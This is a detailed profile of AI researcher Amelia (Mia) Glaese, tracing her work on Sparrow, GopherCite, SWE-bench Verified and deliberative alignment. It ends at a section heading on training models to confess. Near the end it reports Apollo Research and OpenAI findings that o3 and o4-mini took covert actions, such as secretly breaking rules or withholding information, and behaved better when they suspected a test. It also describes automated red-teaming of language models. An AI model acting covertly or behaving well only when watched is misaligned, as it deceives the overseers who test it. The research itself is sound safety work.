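# Amelia (Mia) Glaese: from language research at DeepMind to research and safety at OpenAI

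## Who is Amelia Glaese, and what does the public record show?

Amelia Glaese, who also goes by Mia, is a machine-learning researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She works on language models, which are neural networks that learn to write and converse by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text. She specializes in a later stage of training, in which people rate, compare and correct what the model writes and developers use those judgements to change how it behaves. Much of this work falls under alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what people intend, within the limits they set.

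Glaese signs her papers as Amelia but appears as Mia in press coverage of her work at OpenAI and in *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space podcast interview from February 2026. Searching under only one first name will miss a good part of her career. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), her best-known paper, introduced Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained to follow written rules at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. OpenAI made her vice president of research and safety in July 2026, her latest documented post, according to Maxwell Zeff in Wired.

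### Career timeline

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2021 | At DeepMind | Her name on DeepMind papers of that year |
| September 2022 | First of 34 authors on the Sparrow paper | Glaese and colleagues |
| Around 2023 | Move to OpenAI | No dated document has surfaced |
| Mid to late 2024 | At OpenAI, working on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified | Latent Space |
| February 2026 | Vice president of research | Latent Space |
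| July 2026 | Vice president of research and safety | Zeff |

No reliable public source for her education, or for any work before DeepMind, has turned up.

The date of her move to OpenAI is uncertain. Some accounts give 2023, but without an announcement or a statement from her to support it. On the podcast, the host asked Glaese whether she had belonged to the original team behind SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to measure and compare models) that OpenAI published in 2024. She said yes, and added that the company's frontier-evaluations and human data teams had built it together. So she was at OpenAI by then, and possibly much earlier.

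Sources differ slightly on Glaese's role before July 2026. On the podcast she called herself "a VP of research" and named her teams as Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), human data and alignment. The episode's written introduction lists frontier evaluations instead of Codex. Her own list is probably right, because she said only that her teams work a lot with the frontier-evaluations group, where her fellow guest Olivia Watkins is a researcher. Five months later Zeff gave her title as vice president of research and head of alignment, which fits her account, but neither source says when she became vice president.

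The news reports of the July promotion all trace back to Zeff's story in Wired. Zeff had seen a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who also gave Wired a statement welcoming "Mia Glaese's leadership across research and safety". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Yi Wei Wong's *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, for Bloomberg, relay that story, so they add little independent support. Hardly any is needed, since an executive's statement about who now reports to whom is good evidence for a job title.

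It is less clear what happened to the post afterwards. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a series of departures and cited another Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment were in the middle of a "messy reorganization". The article does not mention Glaese. No known public document confirms that she still held the July title in December 2026.

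### How developers train a language model

Glaese's work at DeepMind and OpenAI relies on the same few techniques. The first trains a neural network to predict text, and it needs no human judgement because the text itself supplies the right answers. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.6, about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.11. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

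A language model trained to continue text is not necessarily a good assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, because many web pages look like that. A well-chosen prompt can partly fix this. Glaese and colleagues began with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and placed a hand-written sample conversation before each dialogue so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation. They did not change the model's parameters at that point.

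The rest comes from post-training, which is all training after the first pass over large amounts of text and is meant to make the model useful and well behaved. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers, with the same next-token penalty as before. This works, but someone has to supply the good answers, and imitation alone teaches the model little about which of two passable answers is better.

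### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A program can compute the score in chess or a video game, but no such program exists for a helpful conversation, which is why Glaese and colleagues say they use human judgements instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model is trained on human judgements to score another model's answers, and that other model is trained to produce answers that score highly.

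The process begins with comparisons. A rater sees a conversation and two possible replies, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers tend to prefer this to asking for marks out of ten, because people use such scales differently. One rater's 6 is another's 8, though both may agree on which reply they would rather have received. (Sparrow's raters often chose the best of several replies, and the chosen reply then became the next turn of the conversation.)

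Human verdicts are too slow and expensive for the training itself, which may need a score for each of a very large number of attempts. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train the reward model, which reads a reply in its context and outputs a single number, r. The usual assumption linking those numbers to human choices is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

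The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater would choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.0 gives about 88%. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters, so a reward of 5.2 means nothing on its own. This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. The Elo rating system in chess uses a version of it to turn a gap in ratings into an expected result, so Glaese and colleagues call their preference models "Elo" models. A gap of 1.0 in reward equals roughly 174 points of chess rating.

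The same idea applies to more than two replies. The probability of a reply winning is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the replies. Adding a third reply, also scoring 0.2, lowers A's chance of coming first from 73% to about 58%.

The reward model learns much as the language model did, through a penalty on wrong predictions. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −log(0.73), about 0.31, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose B, the penalty is about 1.31, and training pushes them closer together, nearly three times as strongly. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores should settle near values that reproduce the raters' choices, including for replies that no rater has seen. Whether the method works depends largely on how well the scores do this for unfamiliar replies.

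The language model itself changes only after that. It writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters. Glaese and colleagues used an algorithm called advantage actor-critic, in which the "actor" is the language model and the "critic" is another model that predicts the score. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5. If the reply scores 1.2, it beats the prediction by 0.7, and the algorithm makes the tokens in that reply more probable. If it scores 0.2, it falls short by 0.3, and the algorithm makes them less probable. The Sparrow team also used a reward model without further training, by having the language model draft several replies and showing the user the one with the highest score.

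The improved model then generates new replies, raters judge them, and the new comparisons go into the reward model's training data. Repeating this cycle matters because a reward model trained only on an early system's clumsy replies has little basis for scoring the more polished replies of a later one.

The danger is that reinforcement learning strongly optimizes the reward, which is only a stand-in for human approval. If raters slightly prefer long or confident replies, the reward model will learn that preference, and the language model may end up verbose and overconfident. Developers usually guard against this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. For instance, if training makes a reply 20 times as probable as it was originally, and the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of that ratio (about 3.0), the reply's reward falls by 0.3.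 The penalty limits drift but doesn't correct the raters' mistakes.

Glaese and colleagues write that human supervision works only if the people providing it are well informed and motivated, and if the data collection is robust to their errors. Their own raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and often lacked the knowledge to tell whether a statement matched its evidence. The team gave participants an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks, and accepted that some disagreement would remain. The industry calls this kind of work "human data". It includes collecting ratings, comparisons, written examples and expert reviews from people to train or test models. One of the three teams Glaese listed on the podcast does this full time.

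### Reading the credits

Groups do almost all the work in this field, so a name on a paper doesn't by itself show what that person did. By custom in machine learning, the first author did most of the hands-on work and the last is a senior researcher who supervised it. The order of the names in between follows no fixed rule. Some large projects list everyone alphabetically, so position doesn't indicate anyone's role.

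The Sparrow paper lists Glaese first among its 34 authors. An asterisk marks her, Nat McAleese, Maja Trebacz and John Aslanides as equal contributors, so she can fairly be described as one of four main contributors. The usual short citation, "Glaese et al.", leaves out the other three, which makes it easy to give her too much credit. The four names are not in alphabetical order, but the note on equal contribution gives no reason to read their order as a ranking. Lisa Anne Hendricks and Geoffrey Irving are the last two names, where supervisors are usually listed, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is fourth from the end. A place on the list doesn't show what someone did, which could be anything from writing training code to running the company.

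Contribution statements give more detail, and the Sparrow paper has one, as many long machine-learning papers now do. These statements typically list who worked on which parts of a project, such as the reward models, the collection of ratings or the writing, and may name who led each part. They can show whether someone worked on a part, but they are weaker evidence of how much that person did or whose idea it was, because the authors agree on the wording among themselves and a verb like "contributed" can describe a week's work or a year's.

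There is even less evidence about individual work inside a company, because a manager's title shows what she is responsible for, but not what she made. The podcast's written introduction calls Glaese an "original coauthor" of SWE-bench Verified, but when asked about it, Glaese credited two teams. Watkins, describing a later analysis of the benchmark's faults, said that by "we" she mostly meant other colleagues. For the OpenAI years, the sources can often support only the claim that a team under Glaese built something, and even that requires knowing which teams she ran at the time.

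## What did she help to build at DeepMind?

Sparrow drew on four earlier DeepMind papers, all of which Glaese co-authored. She was a main contributor to the earliest, on toxic language. In the next three, her only traceable work was on the software for training large models. She was one of two technical leads for Sparrow itself.

### Toxic text, Gopher and automated testing

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to stop a model from producing insults and threats. The paper lists Glaese as one of six equal contributors. The team removed toxic documents from the training data, discarded toxic outputs and steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text. According to an automatic classifier, these measures together cut the share of harmless prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 44% to 1%. But human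 raters mostly disagreed when the classifier flagged the detoxified model's text, and many of the false alarms were mentions of identity groups. Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about ethnic minorities or in African-American English. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had reported similar damage a few months earlier.

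In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The team tested it on 152 tasks. It beat the best published result from earlier language models on about 81% of the 124 tasks that had one. A hand-written prompt was enough to make it hold a conversation, though it still stated falsehoods with confidence. Safety was a central motive for the project. The team argued that machines must be able to discuss subtle cases if they are to do what people want in them. Glaese is listed 20th of 80 authors, which doesn't show what part of the model she worked on.

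*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) then used Gopher to test itself. One copy wrote questions, another answered them as a chatbot, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. This exposed many failures, including some that human testers had missed, but it could find only what the classifier recognized. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, supervised the research. Glaese and six colleagues wrote the reinforcement-learning code that trained the questioner to provoke worse replies. GopherCite and Sparrow reused this training setup.

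### GopherCite: answers with quotations

A fluent answer from a language model may be false, and checking it takes work. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher to quote a source so that its answers would be easier to check. Their system, GopherCite, sends the user's question to Google Search, collects the top pages and drafts many answers, each from a single page. Every draft contains a claim, the page's title and a quotation. The software restricts the quotation to text that appears word for word on the page, so the model cannot make one up.

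A reward model then scores the drafts, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If that score falls below a threshold, GopherCite replies "I don't know" instead. The operator can raise the threshold to get fewer but better answers.

Human raters counted an answer as good if it was both plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The team used questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a set from a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations.

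| Questions | Good answers when answering everything | Good answers when declining about 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (115 questions) | 80% | 90% |
| ELI5 (121 questions) | 67% | 80% |

Answers and evidence that people selected scored 83.5% on the same set of Natural Questions. With so few questions, the margins of error are 6 or 7 percentage points, so GopherCite was close to the human standard. On ELI5, raters preferred its answers to popular Reddit answers 43% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

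When GopherCite declines to answer questions, it withholds good answers as well as bad ones. Out of 100 Natural Questions, it would give about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it answered them all. If it answered only 70, with 90% of those answers good, it would give 63 good and 7 bad. Declining therefore avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does more harm than a missing one.

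An accurate quotation can still support a false claim. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to draw out common misconceptions, they judged 59% of the answers from one version of GopherCite plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative.

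The format is part of the problem. Few web pages explain that Red Bull doesn't give you wings, so the model has little to quote in support of the true answer. A page can also be wrong. And because the reward model is given only the quotation, not the rest of the page, it can't detect when a selective quotation leaves out important context. Menick and colleagues suggested adding a second model to look for evidence against the claim. This idea comes from debate, a proposal that Irving and others published in 2018, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a human judge.

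The paper lists Glaese seventh of 11 authors, as Mia rather than the name she usually signs with. According to its contribution statement, she worked on the infrastructure for reinforcement learning and for fine-tuning large models. Nat McAleese and Vladimir Mikulik proposed putting the quotations inside the model's answers, and McAleese and Irving supervised the project.

### Sparrow's rules and reward models

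GopherCite could answer single questions but not follow-ups. Sparrow could hold a conversation, decide when to search and follow written rules. It started from Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, prompted with the hand-written sample conversation described earlier.

Glaese and colleagues divided good behavior into 23 rules. Some cover threats, insults and stereotypes. Others forbid Sparrow to claim a body or human feelings, to give medical, legal or financial advice, or to endorse conspiracy theories. Four require it to be useful, for example by staying on topic and not repeating itself. Each rule is short enough for a tester to understand without reading the others. A group of six, which included Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel but not Glaese, handled the work on social questions, including curating the rules.

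Testers then tried to make Sparrow break the rules, which researchers call adversarial probing. Each tester received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. The team collected 14,576 of these conversations. An experiment with 1,078 more supported giving testers specific rules. Testers with a specific rule were more likely to get Sparrow's prompted predecessor to break it than testers who were simply looking for harm. Raters also agreed more about whether a specific rule was broken than about harm in general, scoring 0.53 against 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The broad instruction still had some value, since at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

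The judgements were used to train two kinds of reward model. The preference model learned from comparisons between replies. The rule model takes a conversation and the question "Did Sparrow follow the rule?", and gives the probability that the answer is yes. Because the rule is part of the input, a single model can handle all 23 rules. Glaese is listed first among the three people who designed and built the rule model.

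Keeping preference ratings separate from judgements about rules helps because people choosing the most appealing reply may unknowingly reward one that breaks a rule. When the team trained a version on preferences alone, raters liked it much more than the prompted model, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule model and adversarial conversations reduced violations. Separate judgements also let developers change how much a rule counts without collecting all the ratings again.

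The team first fine-tuned Chinchilla on replies that raters had preferred and that followed the rules, then applied reinforcement learning. Training conversations began with ELI5 questions, human conversations or hostile questions that a language model generated using the method of Perez and colleagues. Sparrow also wrote the user's turns to continue some conversations. Each reply received rewards for preference and rule-following, minus small penalties for length and a large one for bad formatting.

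All this needed five versions of Chinchilla in memory at once. The team made them fit by freezing 64 of the model's 80 layers and sharing the frozen part among all five. Glaese and John Aslanides are listed first among the people who built the training infrastructure, so such engineering was a large part of her documented work.

### One question through the system

In one published conversation, a user asked Sparrow for the speed of light, and then asked, "How about in water?" To reply to a question like this, Sparrow drafts four answers without searching. It also writes two search queries, which have to supply what the user left out, such as "speed of light in water". It takes two results from each query, keeps up to 500 characters of each, and drafts an answer from each fragment. In a step called reranking, the reward models score all eight drafts, and the user sees the highest-scoring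 one, along with the quoted fragment if it has one. In this case, Sparrow answered 225,000 kilometers per second and quoted a page from Olympus, the optics company.

The score for each draft is

score = sigmoid(preference − average preference) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the draft follows each of the n rules. Suppose that every draft has a 95% chance of following every rule. If a draft with a clear quotation scores 2 points above the average preference, its total is 0.88 × 0.95, or about 0.84. If a vaguer draft from memory is only 0.5 above the average, it gets 0.62 × 0.95, or about 0.59, and loses.

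This formula penalizes a single violation surprisingly little. With 23 rules, a draft that has only a 1% chance of following one of them, but is certain to follow the rest, keeps about 82% of its score. If it is 3 points above the average preference, its total is 0.78. A draft that is certain to follow every rule but is only 1 point above average gets 0.73, so the draft that almost certainly breaks a rule ranks higher. These numbers are invented, but they show why the preference model has to be fairly good too.

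### What the tests found

Sparrow's best-known figure is 78%. This is how often raters found its answer both plausible and supported when a question called for facts and Sparrow supplied evidence. The simpler systems did better than one might expect:

| System | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla with a prompt, always searching | 61% |
| Chinchilla with a prompt, best of eight drafts | 71% |
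| Fine-tuned on good replies, best of eight drafts | 76% |
| Sparrow, with reinforcement learning, best of eight drafts | 78% |

The gap between the bottom two rows is within the margin of error, so on this measure reinforcement learning added little to fine-tuning and reranking. Its advantage was clearer with fewer than eight drafts to choose from. The model trained with it reached 68% with two drafts, while the fine-tuned model reached 57% with one.

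As with GopherCite, an answer supported by evidence could still be false. To get a rough idea of accuracy, some of the researchers fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and judged about 80% of Sparrow's factual answers true or mostly true. They also warned that anyone trying to catch Sparrow in an error could easily do so.

When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. This figure covers 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the four on usefulness and a general rule against harm. Prompted Chinchilla and the fine-tuned model had higher rates, which the paper shows only on a chart. Raters also preferred Sparrow's replies to those of two prompted versions of Chinchilla, one that always searched and one that never did.

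Sparrow was weaker on some rules than the average suggests. Training did not help with those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical or legal advice. In one conversation, a user asked how to sue someone for a slap, and Sparrow explained, with quotations, how to claim for emotional distress. Glaese and colleagues suspected that search was part of the problem, because it often found a convincing page that supported a forbidden answer. They had also collected less data on some of these rules, to protect testers from distressing material.

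### Bias, and the choice of rules

Sparrow could follow its rules and still be biased. The rule against stereotypes applies to one conversation at a time, so Sparrow would still satisfy it if it rarely named a woman when asked about notable scientists. Because such a pattern is visible only across many answers, the team measured how often the model's answers matched a stereotype, on a scale from −1 (never) to 1 (always), where 0 is balanced.

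On Winogender, a test about pronouns and occupations, the score rose from 0.06 for prompted Chinchilla to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On questions from another test, BBQ, where the right answer was "I don't know", it rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. These scores are small, but higher scores are worse on both tests. On the harder part of a third test, Winobias, both models were about 36 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer fitted the stereotype.

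Most of the increase on BBQ seems to have come from the trained model being less willing to say that it didn't know. Its accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell from 87% to 65%, and its guesses leaned towards stereotypes. Perhaps raters had rewarded answers over refusals, though the paper doesn't establish this. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the model declined every BBQ question with Sparrow's usual prompt and the researchers had to show it five worked examples first.

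Glaese and colleagues do not dispute that rule-following failed to remove bias, but they leave the problem unsolved. They are candid that their methods address only harms visible in a single conversation, and they cite the earlier detoxification papers, including the one Glaese co-wrote, as warnings that fixing those harms can make wider biases worse.

The researchers were also open about a second objection, that they had decided what good behavior was. They replied that they had consulted published work on harmful language and a legal expert, and that they meant the rules as a trial of the method, to be expanded before any real use. They wanted users and affected groups to help write future rules, but doubted that participation alone would settle every dispute. They also acknowledged that the same training could enforce harmful rules just as easily.

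The people who judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule were also a narrow group. All of them lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as a first language and had a university degree, and 81% were white. Inviting more people to write the rules would not have changed this group.

### After Sparrow

DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, though Hassabis said in January 2023 that it might enter a private beta that year. Google instead launched its chatbot Bard in March, using a different model, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, the following month. OpenAI later used a different form of Sparrow's training on written rules in a method called deliberative alignment.

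Glaese's two closest senior collaborators also left DeepMind. Irving, who supervised Sparrow with McAleese and Lisa Anne Hendricks, went to the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. His latest documented post there is chief scientist. McAleese, the other technical lead on Sparrow, moved to OpenAI, where by 2024 he was training language models to find mistakes in code written by other models. His employer at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

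## What have she and her teams done at OpenAI?

By February 2026, Glaese was running OpenAI's Codex, human data and alignment teams. It isn't clear when she took charge of each, because OpenAI's public credits group people under broad headings and seldom show who managed whom. She was at OpenAI by early August 2024, when the company's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report, listed her alphabetically among its contributors.

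OpenAI's credits for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, list her as a contributor to the reasoning research and under both "supporting leadership" and "safety leadership". *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 2025) lists her under "executive leadership" with the chief executive, Sam Altman. She therefore had senior responsibility for safety well over a year before her promotion in July 2026.

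### Did she lead post-training?

None of these credits gives Glaese the title of post-training leader at OpenAI, though profiles often describe her as one. Other people are known to have run the team called Post-Training. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman co-led it from 2022 to 2024, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Liam Fedus ran it for part of the time after that. Max Schwarzer was the post-training lead in August 2025, according to a TechCrunch story republished by Ammon News as *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. Schwarzer left for Anthropic in March 2026, as exchange4media reported in *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), and no known document names Glaese as his successor.

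Her teams do post-training in the broader sense of the word, though. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data*, an undated job advertisement, describes a team that turns human feedback into training data and tests. Another advertisement, *Research Engineer, Codex*, describes a research team that builds the data, graders and training methods for the company's next agents. A third, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, is for work in a group with "post-training" in its name, so the work is spread over several teams. The evidence supports saying that Glaese led teams that do post-training, but not that she led all post-training at OpenAI.

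### Building SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented product of her OpenAI years is a coding benchmark. Researchers at Princeton released the original, SWE-bench, in 2023. They collected problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes that had fixed them. An AI agent receives the text of a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix must pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the problem has been solved. The second passes on the old code and checks whether the agent has broken anything else.

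OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous abilities. Coding skill matters there because a model that can program without help is closer to acting on its own. But some SWE-bench problems were close to impossible. In one, the bug report described a scikit-learn function that ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the tests, a solution had to include a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's developers had settled on in a later discussion, which an agent had no way to know. Problems like this made models look less capable than they were, which is a dangerous error in a safety test.

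*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI repaired the benchmark. OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers, who had to pass a test based on 50 problems that its engineers had already labeled. Each of 1,699 problems went to three developers, who independently rated from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a good solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a problem.

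The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. The team removed 68.3% of the problems for these or other faults, then chose 500 of the roughly 540 left, keeping as many of the hard ones as it could. Even so, the reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, while 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of that increase could have come from the new set having easier problems. OpenAI checked this by grouping problems by estimated difficulty, and found that scores had risen within those groups too. This supports its view that the filter had removed broken problems and not just hard ones.

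Glaese is tenth of the 16 authors, the first six of whom are marked as equal contributors. On the Latent Space podcast, she gave credit to two teams. Both facts fit the role of a manager better than that of the main designer.

### Why OpenAI abandoned it

SWE-bench Verified became the score that AI companies quoted when they released a new model. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

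The company took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
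| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows what "too narrow" means. The task is to draw diagrams that include type information. The original developer happened to write a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests try to import it by name. A solution without a function of that name crashes before the tests check any diagrams, even if it draws them perfectly.

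OpenAI's example of "too wide" is a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original code change fixed three bugs in one function, but the benchmark's description mentions only the last. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

These are much the same faults that the 2024 review was meant to remove. Watkins, Glaese's fellow guest on the podcast, said that a bad test is far easier to spot when you have a strong model's attempt in front of you. That seems a fair explanation, since a reviewer who sees only the official solution can easily overlook that another would work just as well.

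The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. The introduction to the podcast episode wrongly gives it as more than 60% of the benchmark's remaining problems. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass any of them without having seen the answer, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%, and the best models had already scored 80.9%.

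That ceiling is approximate. A model could guess a function name by luck, which would raise it. The 362 problems that nobody rechecked may also have faults, although o3 had solved them consistently, so their tests can be passed. The creators of the original SWE-bench put the ceiling higher, between 87% and 95%, according to Latent Space's introduction, which would mean models could still improve on the benchmark.

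The stronger reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new option called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it passed because it recalled that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark's score, slightly more than the industry's gain over the previous six months.

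To see whether other companies' models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details that the model could have got only from training. A second model rated how much was revealed, and a third checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer. All three tested models could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Gemini produced the official fix, including line numbers, from little more than a problem's identification number. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

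OpenAI published striking examples of memorization, but not the share of problems each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores for it. The company had already warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems. Benchmark authors often add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers filter a test out of their training data. Glaese pointed out on the podcast that this can't work when the problems come from public code that doesn't contain the string.

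OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI, SWE-bench Pro, which covers more projects and several programming languages. The same questioning revealed much less leakage there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI's models trailed Google's on the new benchmark at the time, so the choice was not obviously self-serving.

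### How Glaese thinks about tests

Glaese said in the interview that a benchmark is most useful when it measures something important and the best models solve perhaps 20% of it, because developers then have something to work towards. Once scores are near the top, she said, a gain of 0.1 points means almost nothing. She did not regard SWE-bench Verified as a mistake, but said that by 2026 it was partly measuring whether an agent could guess the name of a function. She expected that SWE-bench Pro would also have to be replaced eventually.

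She also defended having three reviews per problem, which the host had suggested was a luxury. She said reviewers had to understand each fix in the context of a whole project, and "maybe we should have done more". The later audit, which had at least twice as many reviewers per problem, supports her view.

Her main criticism of automatic tests is that they can show that a fix works but miss much else that programmers value, such as whether the code is clean, whether others can maintain it, and whether it solves the problem the way the team would have wanted. She asked whether the maintainer of an open-source project would accept the change. She was also looking for tasks that take hours or days, where an agent has to make design decisions that the task description doesn't spell out. When the host suggested scoring agents by the money they could earn, she replied that money, time and complexity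 are all attempts to measure roughly the same thing.

She still thought fast tests were useful. They are cheap, need no people, and produce results that everyone can compare. Human review is slower, and reviewers may disagree, as Glaese knew Sparrow's raters often had.

GDPval, a 2025 benchmark that she co-authored, is an example of the slower approach. Her human data team and the frontier-evaluations team recruited professionals from 44 occupations to write realistic office tasks, and trained reviewers judged the results as a whole. Because the experts wrote the tasks privately, models were less likely to have been trained on them, though OpenAI concedes that the method takes a lot of resources.

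SimpleQA, from 2024, instead uses questions simple enough to grade automatically. Glaese was one of eight authors, led by Jason Wei, who collected 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. In OpenAI's February 2025 tests, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of them correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%.

### Deliberative alignment

Sparrow learned its rules only through a reward model's scores. In December 2024, *Deliberative Alignment*, by Melody Guan, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, described a more direct method, in which the model learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers. The paper lists Glaese last of its 15 authors, where the supervisor's name usually goes.

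The team started with a model that could already reason and had been trained to be helpful, but had seen no safety examples. Training then took these steps:

1. The researchers put the relevant safety policy in front of a user's request and had the model write out its reasoning, with references to the policy, and then an answer.
2. Another model, which also had the policy, graded these attempts, and the researchers kept only the good ones.
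3. They deleted the policy from the saved examples and fine-tuned the model on what was left: the request, the reasoning and the answer. To imitate these examples, the model had to recall the policy from memory.
4. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a grader that had the policy but saw only the answers.

The reasoning was deliberately hidden from the grader in the last step, because rewarding reasoning that looked good might have taught the model to write attractive reasoning while doing something else. Deleting the policy in the third step also saves compute, since safety policies are long and would otherwise have to be supplied with every request.

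In the paper's best-known example, a user asks in a simple code how to take untraceable payments for an adult website. The model decodes the message, notes in its reasoning that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the policy on helping people evade the police, and refuses.

The main result was that o1 became better at resisting such tricks while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those aims usually conflict, because the easiest way to make a model safer is to have it refuse more. OpenAI also reported leading results for o1 on some tests of illicit advice and stereotyped answers. The gains were smaller when the researchers left out either the fine-tuning or the reinforcement learning on safety, so both seem to matter.

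The method is easy to expand because it needs no human-written answers. But models both produced and graded the examples, so if the grader misapplies a policy, the trained model will probably learn the same error. A more basic objection is that a model can repeat a rule in its written reasoning without that reasoning determining its answer. Good behavior in a test also may not carry over to real use.

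Later research gave this second worry some support. In September 2025, the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, co-authored by Glaese. They taught o3 and the smaller o4-mini a short set of principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, and ran the models through 26 tests. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

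Those are large reductions, but the trained models' reasoning also included more remarks that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied how aware the models were of being tested, greater awareness led to less covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing the test, but it is hard to say how much. A few serious failures also remained.

### Training models to confess

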